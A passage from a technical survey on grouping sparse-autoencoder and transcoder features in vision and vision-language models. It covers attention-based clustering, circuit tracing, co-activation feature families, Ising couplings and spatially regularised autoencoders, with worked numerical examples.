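Daujotas reports that such edits work equally well in Kandinsky 2.2 and Stable Cascade, another generator, and released a demonstration in which people can try them. Daujotas gives examples but doesn't measure how often an edit succeeds or changes something else. Daujotas also acknowledges choosing samples that seemed likely to be interesting instead of studying features across many samples, so unexpected behaviour could have gone unnoticed. The method covers only CLIP's pooled embedding. Many newer generators are guided by a language model's internal activations,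 and grouping would have to be adapted to those.

### Clustering by attention

For a model that answers questions about an image, features can be grouped using the model's attention weights as well as the features' directions. When LLaVA processes a word, these weights indicate how strongly it draws on each image patch. VisualScratchpad, a tool by Lim and colleagues that links the image encoder's features to words, uses the weights to choose features and then to group them.

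Its autoencoder is the ordinary ReLU type. The examples below use layer 18 of CLIP's 24 layers, which Lim and colleagues chose because its features tend to match objects. Earlier layers have more features for colours and textures, and later ones more for whole scenes. For each word $t$, the tool averages the attention to patch $p$ over all layers and attention heads (the parallel units that each compute their own weights) of the language model, giving $\alpha_{tp}$. With $z_{pj}$ for the activation of feature $j$ at patch $p$, the feature's score for the word is

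$$s_{tj} = \sum_p \alpha_{tp}\, z_{pj}$$

The score is high if the feature fires strongly in the parts of the image the model attends to. The tool first discards features in the top 2% by mean activation or firing frequency, because features that fire on most images are hard to interpret. It then keeps the 20 highest-scoring features for each word and combines these lists into a table of scores, with a row for each word and a column for each feature. The tool rescales the columns and clusters those whose scores rise and fall together across words. By default, it uses hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most strongly correlated columns or groups, but users can choose k-means or a different distance measure.

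As an invented example, take a picture with four patches, two showing a cat and two showing a sofa. A "fur" feature has the activations 3, 2, 0 and 0, a "whiskers" feature has 2, 0, 0 and 0, and an "upholstery" feature has 0, 0, 4 and 4. A plain average over the patches would rank upholstery first. Suppose the attention over the four patches is 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for "cat", 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for "sleeping", and 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 for "sofa". The scores are then:

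| Word | Fur | Whiskers | Upholstery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Sleeping | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sofa | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.2 |

Fur now ranks first for "cat". The fur and whiskers columns have a correlation of 0.98, so the method groups them, while upholstery has a correlation of almost −1 with fur and stays separate. The method doesn't use the features' directions, so it can group whiskers and fur even if clustering by direction would separate them.

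But this also means that the groups depend heavily on location. The image encoder runs only once, so the activations $z_{pj}$ are the same for every word, and only the attention changes. Two features with the same heat map will have perfectly correlated scores whatever they represent. A feature for a cat's collar could easily end up in the same group as the features for the cat, unless the model describes the collar separately and attends to it while doing so. Short answers are also a problem because they have few words to compare. With only two words, every correlation between columns that vary is either 1 or −1.

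### Ablating the groups

What a model attends to may differ from what affects its answer, so VisualScratchpad lets the user ablate a group of features and generate the answer again. In an example from Lim and colleagues, LLaVA-Next-8B's caption for an underwater photograph covered four main topics, and the table of words and features showed four matching groups. Ablating any one group removed its topic from the caption and left the other topics.

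This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single photograph, whose four topics may be unusually easy to separate. Lim and colleagues don't report how often other captions divide as neatly.

In another example, Lim and colleagues asked LLaVA-Next-8B whether an elderly person in a photograph was sitting or standing. The person was standing with a walking frame, but the model answered "sitting". It was attending to the frame, and features for wheelchairs and sitting were active. Ablating these features changed the answer to "standing", but it took two rounds to remove all the features related to sitting. The first group was evidently incomplete, a failure that grouping should prevent. Lim and colleagues note that keeping more than 20 features per word can reduce the number of rounds. The test is also less demanding than the caption example because the question has only two answers, so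 an edit that merely disrupted the model's representation of the person could have produced the right one.

Their third ablation used the well-known drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. The model described a duck, although rabbit features were also active. When Lim and colleagues ablated the duck features and strengthened the rabbit features, the model described a rabbit. Because they made both changes at once, the example does not show whether either change alone would have been enough. It suggests that the image encoder can represent a second interpretation that does not appear in the model's answer.

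In a related case without ablation, the model was asked whether a cup was on a surface or on a hand. It answered "on a surface", although it was attending to the hand and features for knitted gloves were active. It answered correctly when the question mentioned "a hand with a mitten". Lim and colleagues suspect that the model linked the word "hand" only weakly to the visual concept of a glove. If so, a complete and accurate group of visual features can be active and still have little influence on the answer.

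These are single examples that Lim and colleagues picked to illustrate the tool, so they show what can happen but don't give a success rate. The interface is designed for a person working through one image at a time and doesn't directly scale to large automated tests. It also doesn't show what happens to the visual features after they enter the language model.

### Joining features by hand in circuit tracing

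Circuit tracing is a method for following features through the language model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google that accepts images and text. The method produces a graph of which features contributed to an answer and which other features they acted through. The graph is usually too large to read until someone groups its features.

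The features come from transcoders, which have the same form as sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. An MLP is a small network inside each layer of the language model. Unlike an autoencoder's features, which describe the contents of a vector, a transcoder's features describe what a layer adds to it. Yang and colleagues trained one transcoder for each of the model's 34 layers, keeping the 48 largest activations.

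To measure how much one feature contributes to another, they hold the model's non-linear parts, such as its attention patterns, at the values they had for the image and prompt in question. The model is then linear around that input, and the contribution of feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the rate at which $t$'s input changes with it. The contributions arriving at a feature add up to its total input. After pruning, a graph usually has fewer than 2,000 features.

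People then do the grouping. Experts look at the images and texts that most activate each feature, together with maps of where the image encoder attends. They join features that represent similar concepts or have similar effects on the model, and the contribution of one group $S$ to another group $T$ is the sum over their members:

$$A_{S \to T} = \sum_{s \in S} \sum_{t \in T} A_{s \to t}$$

Adding up the contributions of similar features matters because Yang and colleagues often found many near-duplicate visual features firing in the same graph. Suppose four features for a reddish sphere each contribute 0.4 to a feature for Mars, and a feature for the word "planet" contributes 1.0. The word feature ranks first individually, but the four visual features contribute more as a group, with a total of 1.6. Yang and colleagues think the duplicates may arise partly because separate transcoders for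 each layer cannot represent a feature that spans several layers.

They tested some of the groups by transplanting them. They gave the model a picture of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet", then suppressed the Mars features in the middle layers and switched on the visual Earth features from the graph of an Earth picture. The features in later layers and the final answer both changed to Earth. As with the duck and rabbit, this combines a suppression with an insertion, but a specific new answer is less likely to happen by accident than a change from "sitting" to "standing".

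The graphs can also suggest why a model makes a mistake. Gemma said that a hand pictured with six fingers had five. Yang and colleagues found a path from the visual features for a hand to features for the number five, but no feature for six. They concluded that the model was relying on the usual number of fingers instead of counting, possibly because the image encoder represented the extra finger too weakly. Visual similarity can also affect the groups. A picture of a sea otter strongly activated a feature for sea lions, and whoever groups the features has to decide whether to group it with the otter features.

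Yang and colleagues relied on human experts because they consider hand-made circuits the most accurate and interpretable. The work is slow, and computing the examples for about 1,000 features takes 20 hours on an H100 GPU. General image collections were not always enough. For the sea otter, adding 30 otter pictures made the features much easier to interpret, but it could also encourage the experts to see otters in those features. They did not report whether two experts would form the same groups, and they say the amount of manual work makes quantitative evaluation difficult.

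One way around this is not to group the features. In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on the same model and computed five statistics for each graph, such as how many layers its paths cross and how evenly the activation is spread over features. A simple classifier using these statistics reached an AUC of 0.68 on 150 answers, 100 of them hallucinated, which means it would rank a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

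The signal is modest, and ignoring groups can distort it. One of the statistics, the entropy of the activations, rises whenever a concept is split over more features. Its average was 3.75 for correct answers and 3.71 for hallucinated ones. The strongest feature held about 5% of the activation on average. Splitting it into two equal features would raise the entropy by about 0.05 × ln 2, or 0.035, without any change in what the model represents. That is almost as large as the 0.04 difference between correct and hallucinated answers. If the transcoders split some concepts more than others, the statistic would partly measure which concepts an answer involves.

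### Automating the joining

Researchers have begun to automate the grouping step for text-only language models. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave another language model a description of each feature and asked it to form the groups. Annotating a graph by hand can take one or two hours. Their pipeline costs about 60 cents for a graph with 585 features and a few cents for one with 80.

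The graphs come from Gemma-2-2B, a small text-only model, and GPT-5 mini does the annotation:

1. It writes a short description of each feature, based on five texts that activate the feature and the words that the feature makes more or less likely.
2. It receives the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and forms named groups, leaving irrelevant features out.
3. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50, adding each to an existing group, leaving it out or, rarely, starting a new group.
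4. It reviews the result, merging equivalent groups, dropping irrelevant ones and moving misplaced features.

The instructions make the grouping depend on the prompt. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for several southern states might form one group, while features for Texas get their own group because Texas leads to the answer. The instructions also separate features that represent a concept from features that make the model say it, so "Austin" and "say Austin" never share a group.

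Patel and colleagues compared the results on 15 graphs with groups made by people. A language model first summarised each group. In the feature test, a judge had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group, using the features' descriptions. In the text test, the judge had to pick the five texts out of ten that activate features in the group.

| Source of the groups | Feature test | Text test | Features per group |
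|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Pipeline, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The pipeline's large lead in the feature test is not strong evidence that its groups are better. The pipeline forms groups by comparing descriptions, and the test measures whether a description fits the group. Human annotators may have grouped features for reasons that a description leaves out, such as the features' positions in the graph. The text test is closer to what the features respond to, and on that test the pipeline's groups and the annotators' groups do about equally well.

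Another test used 100 questions like the Dallas one, in which the model has to identify a state or country before naming its capital. The pipeline found a group for the state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the relevant features were in the graph but the pipeline missed them. Suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely. These questions have an obvious intermediate step, though. The pipeline did worse on arithmetic, where its groups were too coarse to show the known structure of the calculation.

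Relying on descriptions means that the pipeline ignores how the features are connected. In Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, the grouping uses those connections instead. For each prompt, ADAG records which input words drive a feature and which possible next words the feature supports. It compares two features on both counts, giving an input similarity $r$ and an output similarity $q$, sets negative values to zero and combines them into

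$$S = \frac{2rq}{r + q}$$

When both values are zero, the score is zero. Two features with $r = 0.9$ and $q = 0.8$ get a score of about 0.85. If two features respond to the same input but push the model towards opposite answers, $q$ is zero and so is the score. This matters for steering because the effects of changing opposing features together would partly cancel out. ADAG averages the scores over prompts, then applies spectral clustering, which looks for sets of features that have high scores with one another.

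With 16 groups, on questions about state capitals, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for ordinary k-means. But the groups were not well separated. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when groups overlap, was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. Arora and colleagues still choose the number of groups by hand, so their automated method requires judgement, as choosing $\tau$ does in the CLIP case study. They used the language model's own neurons instead of learned features, but the grouping step works for either.

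*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) takes a third approach, grouping features that have the same role and the same name, such as those that consistently activate most strongly on "Texas". It tests the groups with a swap, suppressing the features for one entity and strengthening those for another. It compares this with a similar swap of features chosen only for their influence in the graph. This baseline would be useful for images too, since neither the Mars swap nor the duck-rabbit edit rules out a similar effect from changing other influential features.

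To extend these pipelines to vision-language models, researchers would have to give the annotator descriptions of visual features, but Yang and colleagues consider current methods of producing them automatically too expensive. Each image takes up 256 positions in Gemma's input, but can reveal no more about a feature than a single word would. The near-duplicates should be easy to group, since they would presumably receive almost the same description. A feature for sea lions that fires on an otter would be harder to group, because its description would not show that it helps to identify otters.

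Groups from separate inputs can also be combined. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) groups the features in each of many language-model circuits that perform similar tasks, then clusters the features by how often they land in the same group. For circuits that continue a sequence, such as a numbered list, this produced one set of features that detect an opening bracket and another set that detect repeated context. These sets do not depend on a single input, but they still cover only the tasks that the circuits came from.

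## Grouping features that fire together across many images

Grouping features from a single photograph can combine unrelated things that happen to appear in it. If a cat is lying on a red blanket, the blanket's features fire alongside the cat's, and the activations alone don't show that the pairing is a coincidence. Some researchers therefore group features only if they regularly fire together across a whole dataset. Whiskers and pointed ears should appear together in thousands of pictures, unlike cats and red blankets. These groups also carry over to new images, which groups made from one photograph do not.

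Grouping features that fire together predates the use of sparse autoencoders on large models. *Geometric Models with Co-occurrence Groups* (2011) grouped the entries of a sparse image code by fitting a statistical model to which entries were on or off together. These groups allowed efficient compression of face images.

The approach assumes that similar inputs activate similar sets of features, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which studied text, found preliminary evidence from clustering that the set of active features is meaningful as a whole. But when a text's meaning was edited in controlled ways, the changes in the set did not match the changes a person would see. Counting how often features fire together across many inputs may average out some of this noise, but rare features give few examples to count and are also the least likely to reappear when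 the autoencoder is retrained.

### Feature families

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe a full procedure for grouping features by co-activation. They developed it on text, training separate TopK autoencoders on embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. Each embedding represents a whole abstract as one vector, much as CLIP's pooled embedding represents a whole image.

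They call their groups feature families. A family has a "parent" feature that fires often and stands for a broad concept, and several "child" features that fire less often and stand for narrower ones. Let $A_{ik}$ be 1 if feature $i$ fires on input $k$ and 0 otherwise. The strength of the link between features $i$ and $j$ is

$$C^{\text{norm}}_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k A_{ik}A_{jk}}{f_i + \epsilon}, \qquad f_i = \sum_k A_{ik}$$

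The numerator counts the inputs on which both features fire, $f_i$ counts those on which feature $i$ fires, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The result is the share of feature $i$'s inputs on which feature $j$ also fires. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Keep only the features whose firing a language model can predict well from a written description.
2. Compute the link strengths and drop every link below a threshold of 0.1.
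3. Build a maximum spanning tree, which keeps the strongest links that connect the features without forming a loop.
4. Point each link from the more frequent feature to the less frequent one.
5. Start from each root, a feature that no link points to, and follow the links downwards. The features reached from a root form a family, and branches further down form sub-families.
6. Remove the parent features, rebuild the tree and search again, for three rounds in total. Discard near-duplicates, meaning families that share more than 60% of their combined members.

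Suppose that in a set of 10,000 images, "sofa" fires on 500, "cat" on 400, "tabby" on 80 and "Siamese" on 50. The "cat" feature also fires on 72 of the tabby images and 45 of the Siamese ones. The strength of a link is the number of images on which both features fire, divided by the count for one of them. This example divides by the smaller count, which gives the larger value, so both breeds have a link of 0.9 to "cat". "Cat" and "sofa" fire together on 100 images, for a link of 0.25, and each breed has a link of 0.2 to "sofa". The two breeds never fire together.

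The tree keeps the links from "cat" to each breed and the link between "cat" and "sofa". Since "sofa" is the most frequent feature, it becomes the root, with "cat" below it and the breeds below "cat". The search returns a sofa family of all four features and a cat sub-family of three. A user would want the sub-family, which groups "tabby" and "Siamese" because both fire with "cat", even though they never fire on the same image.

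The sofa family is a mistake, and it can replace the correct one. The two sets share three of their four combined members, or 75%, so the last step would discard one of them as a duplicate. Raising the threshold to 0.3 would remove the sofa link, but it would also remove genuine weak links.

Absorption causes the opposite problem. When the "Siamese" feature fires in place of "cat", the two share no images, so their link strength is zero and the Siamese feature drops out of the family. The procedure therefore works best on features unaffected by absorption, even though absorption is the fault that most needs repair.

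Very common features also create false links, because the formula does not correct for how often feature $j$ fires. A feature that fires on a fifth of all images, perhaps one for picture borders, has a link of about 0.2 to any unrelated feature that is rarer. This would have mattered less for O'Neill and colleagues, whose smallest autoencoders used 16 of 3,072 features per abstract, so the average feature fired on about 0.5% of abstracts.

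### How well the families held up

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether a family has a single meaning by having GPT-4o summarise its members' descriptions and then predict from the summary which abstracts would activate the family. They scored the predictions by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 when there are neither. They also compared how often children fire with their parent and with each other, and how often features fire together inside and outside families. The values below are medians, except for shares.

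| Autoencoder | Features per family | F1 | Parent–child firing relative to child–child | Co-firing inside relative to outside | Share of features in a clean family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics, 3,072 features | 6 | 0.86 | 11.0 | 5.1 | 36% |
| Astrophysics, 6,144 features | 6 | 0.86 | 11.8 | 4.7 | 31% |
| Astrophysics, 9,216 features | 7 | 0.80 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 24% |
| Computer science, 3,072 features | 5 | 0.73 | 2.4 | 8.4 | 23% |
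| Computer science, 6,144 features | 5 | 0.73 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 30% |
| Computer science, 9,216 features | 7 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 41% |

The F1 scores are the best evidence, since the procedure did not use the summaries to form the families. The co-firing ratios are less independent because the procedure groups features that fire together, which guarantees some excess co-firing within families. A similar ratio based on how strongly features fire, which the procedure doesn't use to link features, was between 3.1 and 5.9 in astrophysics but only 0.9 and 1.1 in the two smaller computer science autoencoders. Only 23–41% of features belong to a clean family, defined in the table as one whose summary predicts its firing well, and that share is low for organizing a whole dictionary.

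The families were also meant for steering. In a literature search tool, O'Neill and colleagues changed the feature activations in a query's embedding, and a language model compared the results before and after to judge which of five topics had gone up or down. Changing whole families was about as accurate as changing single features. Turning a family down worked better than rewriting the query in words, but turning one up did not. They suggest that removing a broad topic requires suppressing all its narrow members, while adding it does not require activating them all. The same would probably hold for images, since turning up the features for every breed of cat at once would not describe a real cat.

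Later work on images does not appear to have adopted the spanning-tree procedure. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) instead looked for families of features in InceptionV1 by comparing the features' directions. With a standard autoencoder, there was structure within families, such as the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were fuzzy. A variant designed to study symmetry produced clusters that largely matched families researchers had already proposed for the layer studied. Because the comparison used directions, it leaves open whether co-activation would have separated the standard autoencoder's families more cleanly.

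### Image features and text features

Counting co-activations over images also cannot find groups that span images and text. Since CLIP places an image near its caption, one might expect a single feature to fire on both. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this with a modality score, the share of a feature's average activation that comes from images:

$$m_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_j]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_j] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_j]}$$

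A feature with an average activation of 0.09 on images and 0.01 on text scores 0.9. In all four models that Papadimitriou and colleagues studied (CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2), most scores were close to 0 or 1. Some features scored around 0.5, but when they weighted features by average activation, almost all of the total belonged to features that fire almost only on images or almost only on text.

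Papadimitriou and colleagues also tested how well an embedding's position along each feature's direction separated images from text. Many directions did little better than chance, although those with the highest average activation tended to separate the two well. This suggests that the features do not merely encode whether an input is an image.

Because of the sparsity rule, a feature can fire on only images or only text even when its direction is nearly neutral between them. Image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the shared space, so their scores along the same direction can differ slightly. Suppose a feature needs a score of 0.5 to be among the $k$ largest. If photographs of dogs score 0.6 and captions about dogs score 0.4, the feature fires on every photograph and no caption, although the scores differ by only 0.2.

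To find which image features and text features correspond, Papadimitriou and colleagues introduced the bridge matrix. They run matching images and captions through the autoencoder and compute, for image feature $i$ and text feature $j$,

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\big] \times \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

The first factor is the average product of the two features' activations over matching image-caption pairs. It is large if the text feature tends to fire on the captions of images that activate the image feature. The second factor is the cosine similarity of the two features' directions, and the score is high only if both factors are large.

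In an invented example, an image feature for dogs has the same co-activation, 0.6, with two text features, "dog" and "leash", because captions of dog pictures often mention leashes. Co-activation alone can't separate the two text features. The image feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the "dog" feature and 0.05 with the "leash" feature, so multiplying co-activation by cosine similarity gives scores of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for "dog" and 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for "leash".

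The links are often many-to-many. For example, an image feature for surfboards connects to a cluster of text features for related descriptions. The paper's online tool lets users select a feature and see its strongest links, but users must decide where a group ends. The scores favour features that fire often and strongly, because the first factor doesn't correct for frequency as the feature-family formula does.

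Such links are less necessary for Sparse CLIP, because most of its features fire on both images and text. The images and text that activate a feature may still differ in content. Qin and colleagues show a "British" feature whose top images include currency, buildings and food, while its top words are mostly names of cities.

### Clustering the images instead

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) also used activations over a large image collection, but they clustered the images rather than the features. They trained an autoencoder on CLIP and named each feature after the word whose CLIP text embedding was closest to the feature's direction. They then represented each image in Places365, a collection of scene photographs, by its list of feature activations and clustered these lists with k-means. Each cluster's centre is the average of its images' activations, so its largest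 entries correspond to the features most active on average in those images.

In one cluster, the images and the strongest features all related to farming, which is sensible for a collection of scenes. This supports the claim of Rao and colleagues that similar images have similar activations, but they showed a random selection of clusters without scoring them. When images are clustered, the strongest features at a cluster's centre need not belong to one concept. A farm cluster might include "tractor", "barn" and "cow". The same feature can also be strong in several centres, since cows appear in other kinds of scenes.

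Rao and colleagues' naming step comes closer to grouping features, because it can give several features the same name. One feature fired on arch bridges and another on suspension bridges, and both were closest to the word for bridges. When the researchers added more specific terms to the word list, the two features received different names, so the word list determines how fine the groups are. Features like these may seldom fire on the same photograph, so a shared name can connect them where co-activation would not.

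### Concepts that cover a continuous range

The concepts discussed so far are either present in an image or absent, but others vary continuously, such as the hue of a car or the angle of a head. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that a model may represent such a concept as a manifold, a curve or surface along which the activation vector moves as the value changes. For hue, this could be a loop from red through green and blue back to red. A single direction cannot describe a loop, so capturing it requires a group of features.

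A group can cover the loop in two ways. In capture, a small fixed set of features reconstructs every point. Formally, an autoencoder captures a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ at precision $\varepsilon$ if there is a set $S$ with no more features than the manifold's surrounding space has dimensions, such that

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{M}$$

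A flat loop of hues lies in a plane, so two features are enough to represent it. Both contribute at every hue, and their relative activations indicate the colour. In tiling, each feature responds to one stretch of the loop, with one firing on reds, the next on oranges, and so on, so the whole set is needed to cover every hue.

Bhalla and colleagues call tiling "shattering" when the features' stretches barely overlap, and "dilution" when they overlap heavily, with several redundant features firing at each hue. Features in a shattered range almost never fire together, so grouping only features with high co-activation would put red and blue in different groups, even though both are hues.

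### Recovering the groups from firing patterns

To include features that avoid each other, Bhalla and colleagues use an Ising model, originally a model of magnets in physics. They set $s_i$ to 1 if feature $i$ fires and −1 if it doesn't, and fit the probability of each firing pattern as

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if features $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent given all the other features.

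With only two features, A and B, the coupling is a quarter of the logarithm of (both × neither) / (only A × only B), where "both" is the number of images on which both features fire, and likewise for the other terms. The three invented cases below each have 100 images, and each feature fires on 20 of them.

| Relationship | Both fire | Only A | Only B | Neither | Coupling | Share of A's images with B |
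|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire together | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Independent | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Avoid each other | 1 | 19 | 19 | 61 | −0.44 | 0.05 |

The last column shows the link strength from the feature-family method. At a threshold of 0.1, that method would link the independent pair but not the pair that fires together less often than chance. The coupling works better in both cases.

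After fitting the model, Bhalla and colleagues ignore the signs of the couplings and look for communities, which are sets of features strongly coupled to one another. They then check that the activations within each community vary along only a few dimensions, as they should if the features cover one range.

They first tried this on artificial data with known answers. They made six versions each of eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, spirals and line segments. Each data point was the sum of points from four of these 48 shapes, placed in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 features on this data, varying the number of active features from 3 to 25.

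Capture was best with about four active features. When fewer were active, unrelated shapes shared features, and when more were active, redundant features covered the same region. Even with four, capture was probably incomplete, since most of the shapes need two or three features each and four shapes together would need about ten. The groups were clearest in the couplings at 8 to 16 active features, so grouping after training could succeed even where capture had not.

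Bhalla and colleagues also tested a real model, Llama-3.1-8B, which handles only text. They collected its activations on sentences that varied in one respect, such as a temperature, a year, a day of the week or the code for a colour, and trained five types of autoencoder on those from a middle layer. None captured these ranges of values compactly. Accuracy levelled off only after the number of features far exceeded the number of dimensions of the range, which is the pattern of dilution. In the sentences about years, many features responded to the last digit, and so fired on every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade.

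They then compared five ways of measuring whether two features belong together, using nine features: the three strongest each for colours, days and temperatures. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the share of one feature's firings on which the other also fires) separated the three sets most clearly. Similarity of direction and correlation between activation strengths failed to separate them. The result for conditional co-activation suggests that the simpler count used for feature families may often be enough, although the test was small.

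Applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising procedure found communities for temperature, colour and political bias, though none of these had been specified in advance. It also found one for uncertainty in scientific measurements, which Bhalla and colleagues had not expected. They still consider grouping after training unreliable, because features that respond to several things make the couplings less clear. They would prefer an autoencoder that treats ranges as units from the start.

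These results do not establish that vision-language models work the same way. InceptionV1's curve detectors, which respond to curves at different orientations, suggest that tiling can occur in vision. But one picture can show several objects, so a photograph of a red car beside a blue one would activate both colour features. Exclusion between hue features should be easier to detect in patch vectors than in pooled embeddings, since most patches show only one colour.

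### Things that share scenes

The most serious objection to all these methods is that features may fire together because the things they represent appear in the same scenes, not because they represent the same concept. This may matter less in text. An abstract usually has one subject, so features that fire together on it are probably related. But a photograph can contain a cat, a sofa, a lamp and a window that are related only by being in the same room.

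A higher threshold helps separate things that only sometimes appear together, such as cats and sofas, but not things that almost always do. Suppose a "poodle" feature fires on 50 images, 45 of which also activate "dog", and a "leash" feature has the same counts. A poodle is a kind of dog and a leash is not, but the feature-family formula gives both a link of 0.9. Couplings computed from these counts alone would also be identical.

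Bhalla and colleagues recognise this problem and intend the Ising model to reduce it by removing indirect links. If the features for whiskers and cushions fire together only because cats lie on sofas, their coupling should disappear once the model accounts for the "cat" and "sofa" features. But the coupling between "cat" and "sofa" can remain, because there may be no other feature that explains why they appear together so often. The artificial data could not reveal this weakness because Bhalla and colleagues chose the four shapes in each data point at random, so no two shapes regularly appeared together.

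Also comparing the features' directions, as the bridge matrix does, would probably separate "leash" from "dog". But, like clustering by direction in one image, it could also separate a cat's whiskers from its fur. Bhalla and colleagues point out that features that together capture a range may be nearly at right angles, so strictly requiring similar directions could break up the groups they are looking for.

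Counting co-activations over patches instead of whole images would make the features for a sofa and a cat co-activate less, because the two mostly occupy different patches. But, like clustering by attention, it would favour grouping things in the same place, such as a collar and fur, over separate parts of one animal, such as whiskers and a tail.

Better data would address the problem more directly. Pictures of leashes hanging on hooks and of poodles without leashes would separate the two features' counts, if someone knew in advance which objects tend to appear together. Rao and colleagues show why this matters using Waterbirds-100, a dataset in which every land bird in the training images is on land and every water bird is on water. The test images break this pattern.

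A classifier built on the features reached 82.8% accuracy on the test images. Keeping only the features related to birds raised accuracy to 89.4% overall, and from 71.3% to 86.6% for land birds on water. This worked because bird features and background features were separate. Grouping features by co-activation on the training images could easily have combined a bird with its usual background, which would have made it impossible to remove one without the other.

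The same experiment suggests that a group based on scenes is useful for checking a classifier for shortcuts. If its bird features nearly always fire with its water features, the classifier may rely on the wrong ones. But it would be a mistake to name the group "water bird" and treat it as one concept.

Clustering features by their labels, as *NeuronEye* does, offers a check on these groups that doesn't use how often features fire together. Cat and sofa features can stay in separate clusters even if they often fire in the same images. The check depends on accurate labels, which come from the patches that activate each feature most. If the top patches for a leash feature always include a dog, the leash and dog features may both get the label "dog".

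## Training the autoencoder so that concepts are not split

The grouping methods described so far sort the features of a dictionary that has already been trained. Some researchers see this as repairing splits that training should prevent. A group can leave out features that belong to the concept, and no grouping would be needed if a single feature covered the whole concept.

Ordinary adjustments to training do not stop concepts from being split. Absorption persisted when Chanin and colleagues changed the dictionary size or the sparsity. Preventing it probably requires a different loss, different input vectors, or both. Researchers have tried rewarding features that cover a whole region of an image, and training the dictionary in levels, from broad concepts to narrow ones. Both methods require training a new autoencoder, and the new training rule favours some kinds of concept over others.

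### Why the usual loss ignores the layout of an image

The usual loss for an autoencoder on patch vectors adds up the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty patch by patch. Mencattini and colleagues point out that shuffling the patch vectors doesn't change this total. Each vector activates the same features and adds the same amount to the loss wherever it is.

Suppose a cat covers eight patches, and two features could each reconstruct any of them equally well. The loss is the same whether one feature covers the cat's front half and the other its back half, or the two alternate in a checkerboard pattern.

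The same point can be put in terms of probability. Minimising the loss amounts to finding the most probable activations, given some prior belief about which activations are likely. Because the sparsity penalty is a sum over patches, that prior is a product over patches:

$$p(z_1, \dots, z_P) = \prod_{i=1}^{P} p(z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ holds the feature activations at patch $i$, and $P$ is the number of patches. The product means the patches are independent, so finding a cat in one patch would not make a cat in the next patch more likely. Mencattini and colleagues call this the independence prior.

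They checked the assumption on DINOv2, the image model trained without text. A patch's neighbours predicted its vector better than the same number of random patches from the same image. Nearby patches also had more similar vectors than distant ones in every layer measured, from the first to the last. The vectors therefore contain spatial information that the loss does not use.

The shuffle argument shows that the usual loss does not discourage fragmentation, but it does not show that the loss causes it. Mencattini and colleagues also suspect a more direct cause. When the number of active features is fixed, the dictionary that best reconstructs the vectors may have features that mix pieces of several concepts.

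### A smooth code and a local code

Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, describes each patch with two sets of activations. The smooth code $s_i$ is for content that a patch shares with its neighbours, such as a wall, and the local code $r_i$ is for departures from it, such as a thin pole in front of the wall. The decoder adds the two together to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}_i$. Writing $i \sim j$ for a pair of neighbouring patches, the loss for one image is

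$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_S \sum_i \lVert s_i \rVert_1 + \lambda_R \sum_i \lVert r_i \rVert_1 + \frac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum_{i \sim j} \lVert s_i - s_j \rVert_2^2 + \kappa \sum_i \lVert r_i \rVert_2^2 - \sum_{i \sim j} \lVert r_i - r_j \rVert_2^2\Big]$$

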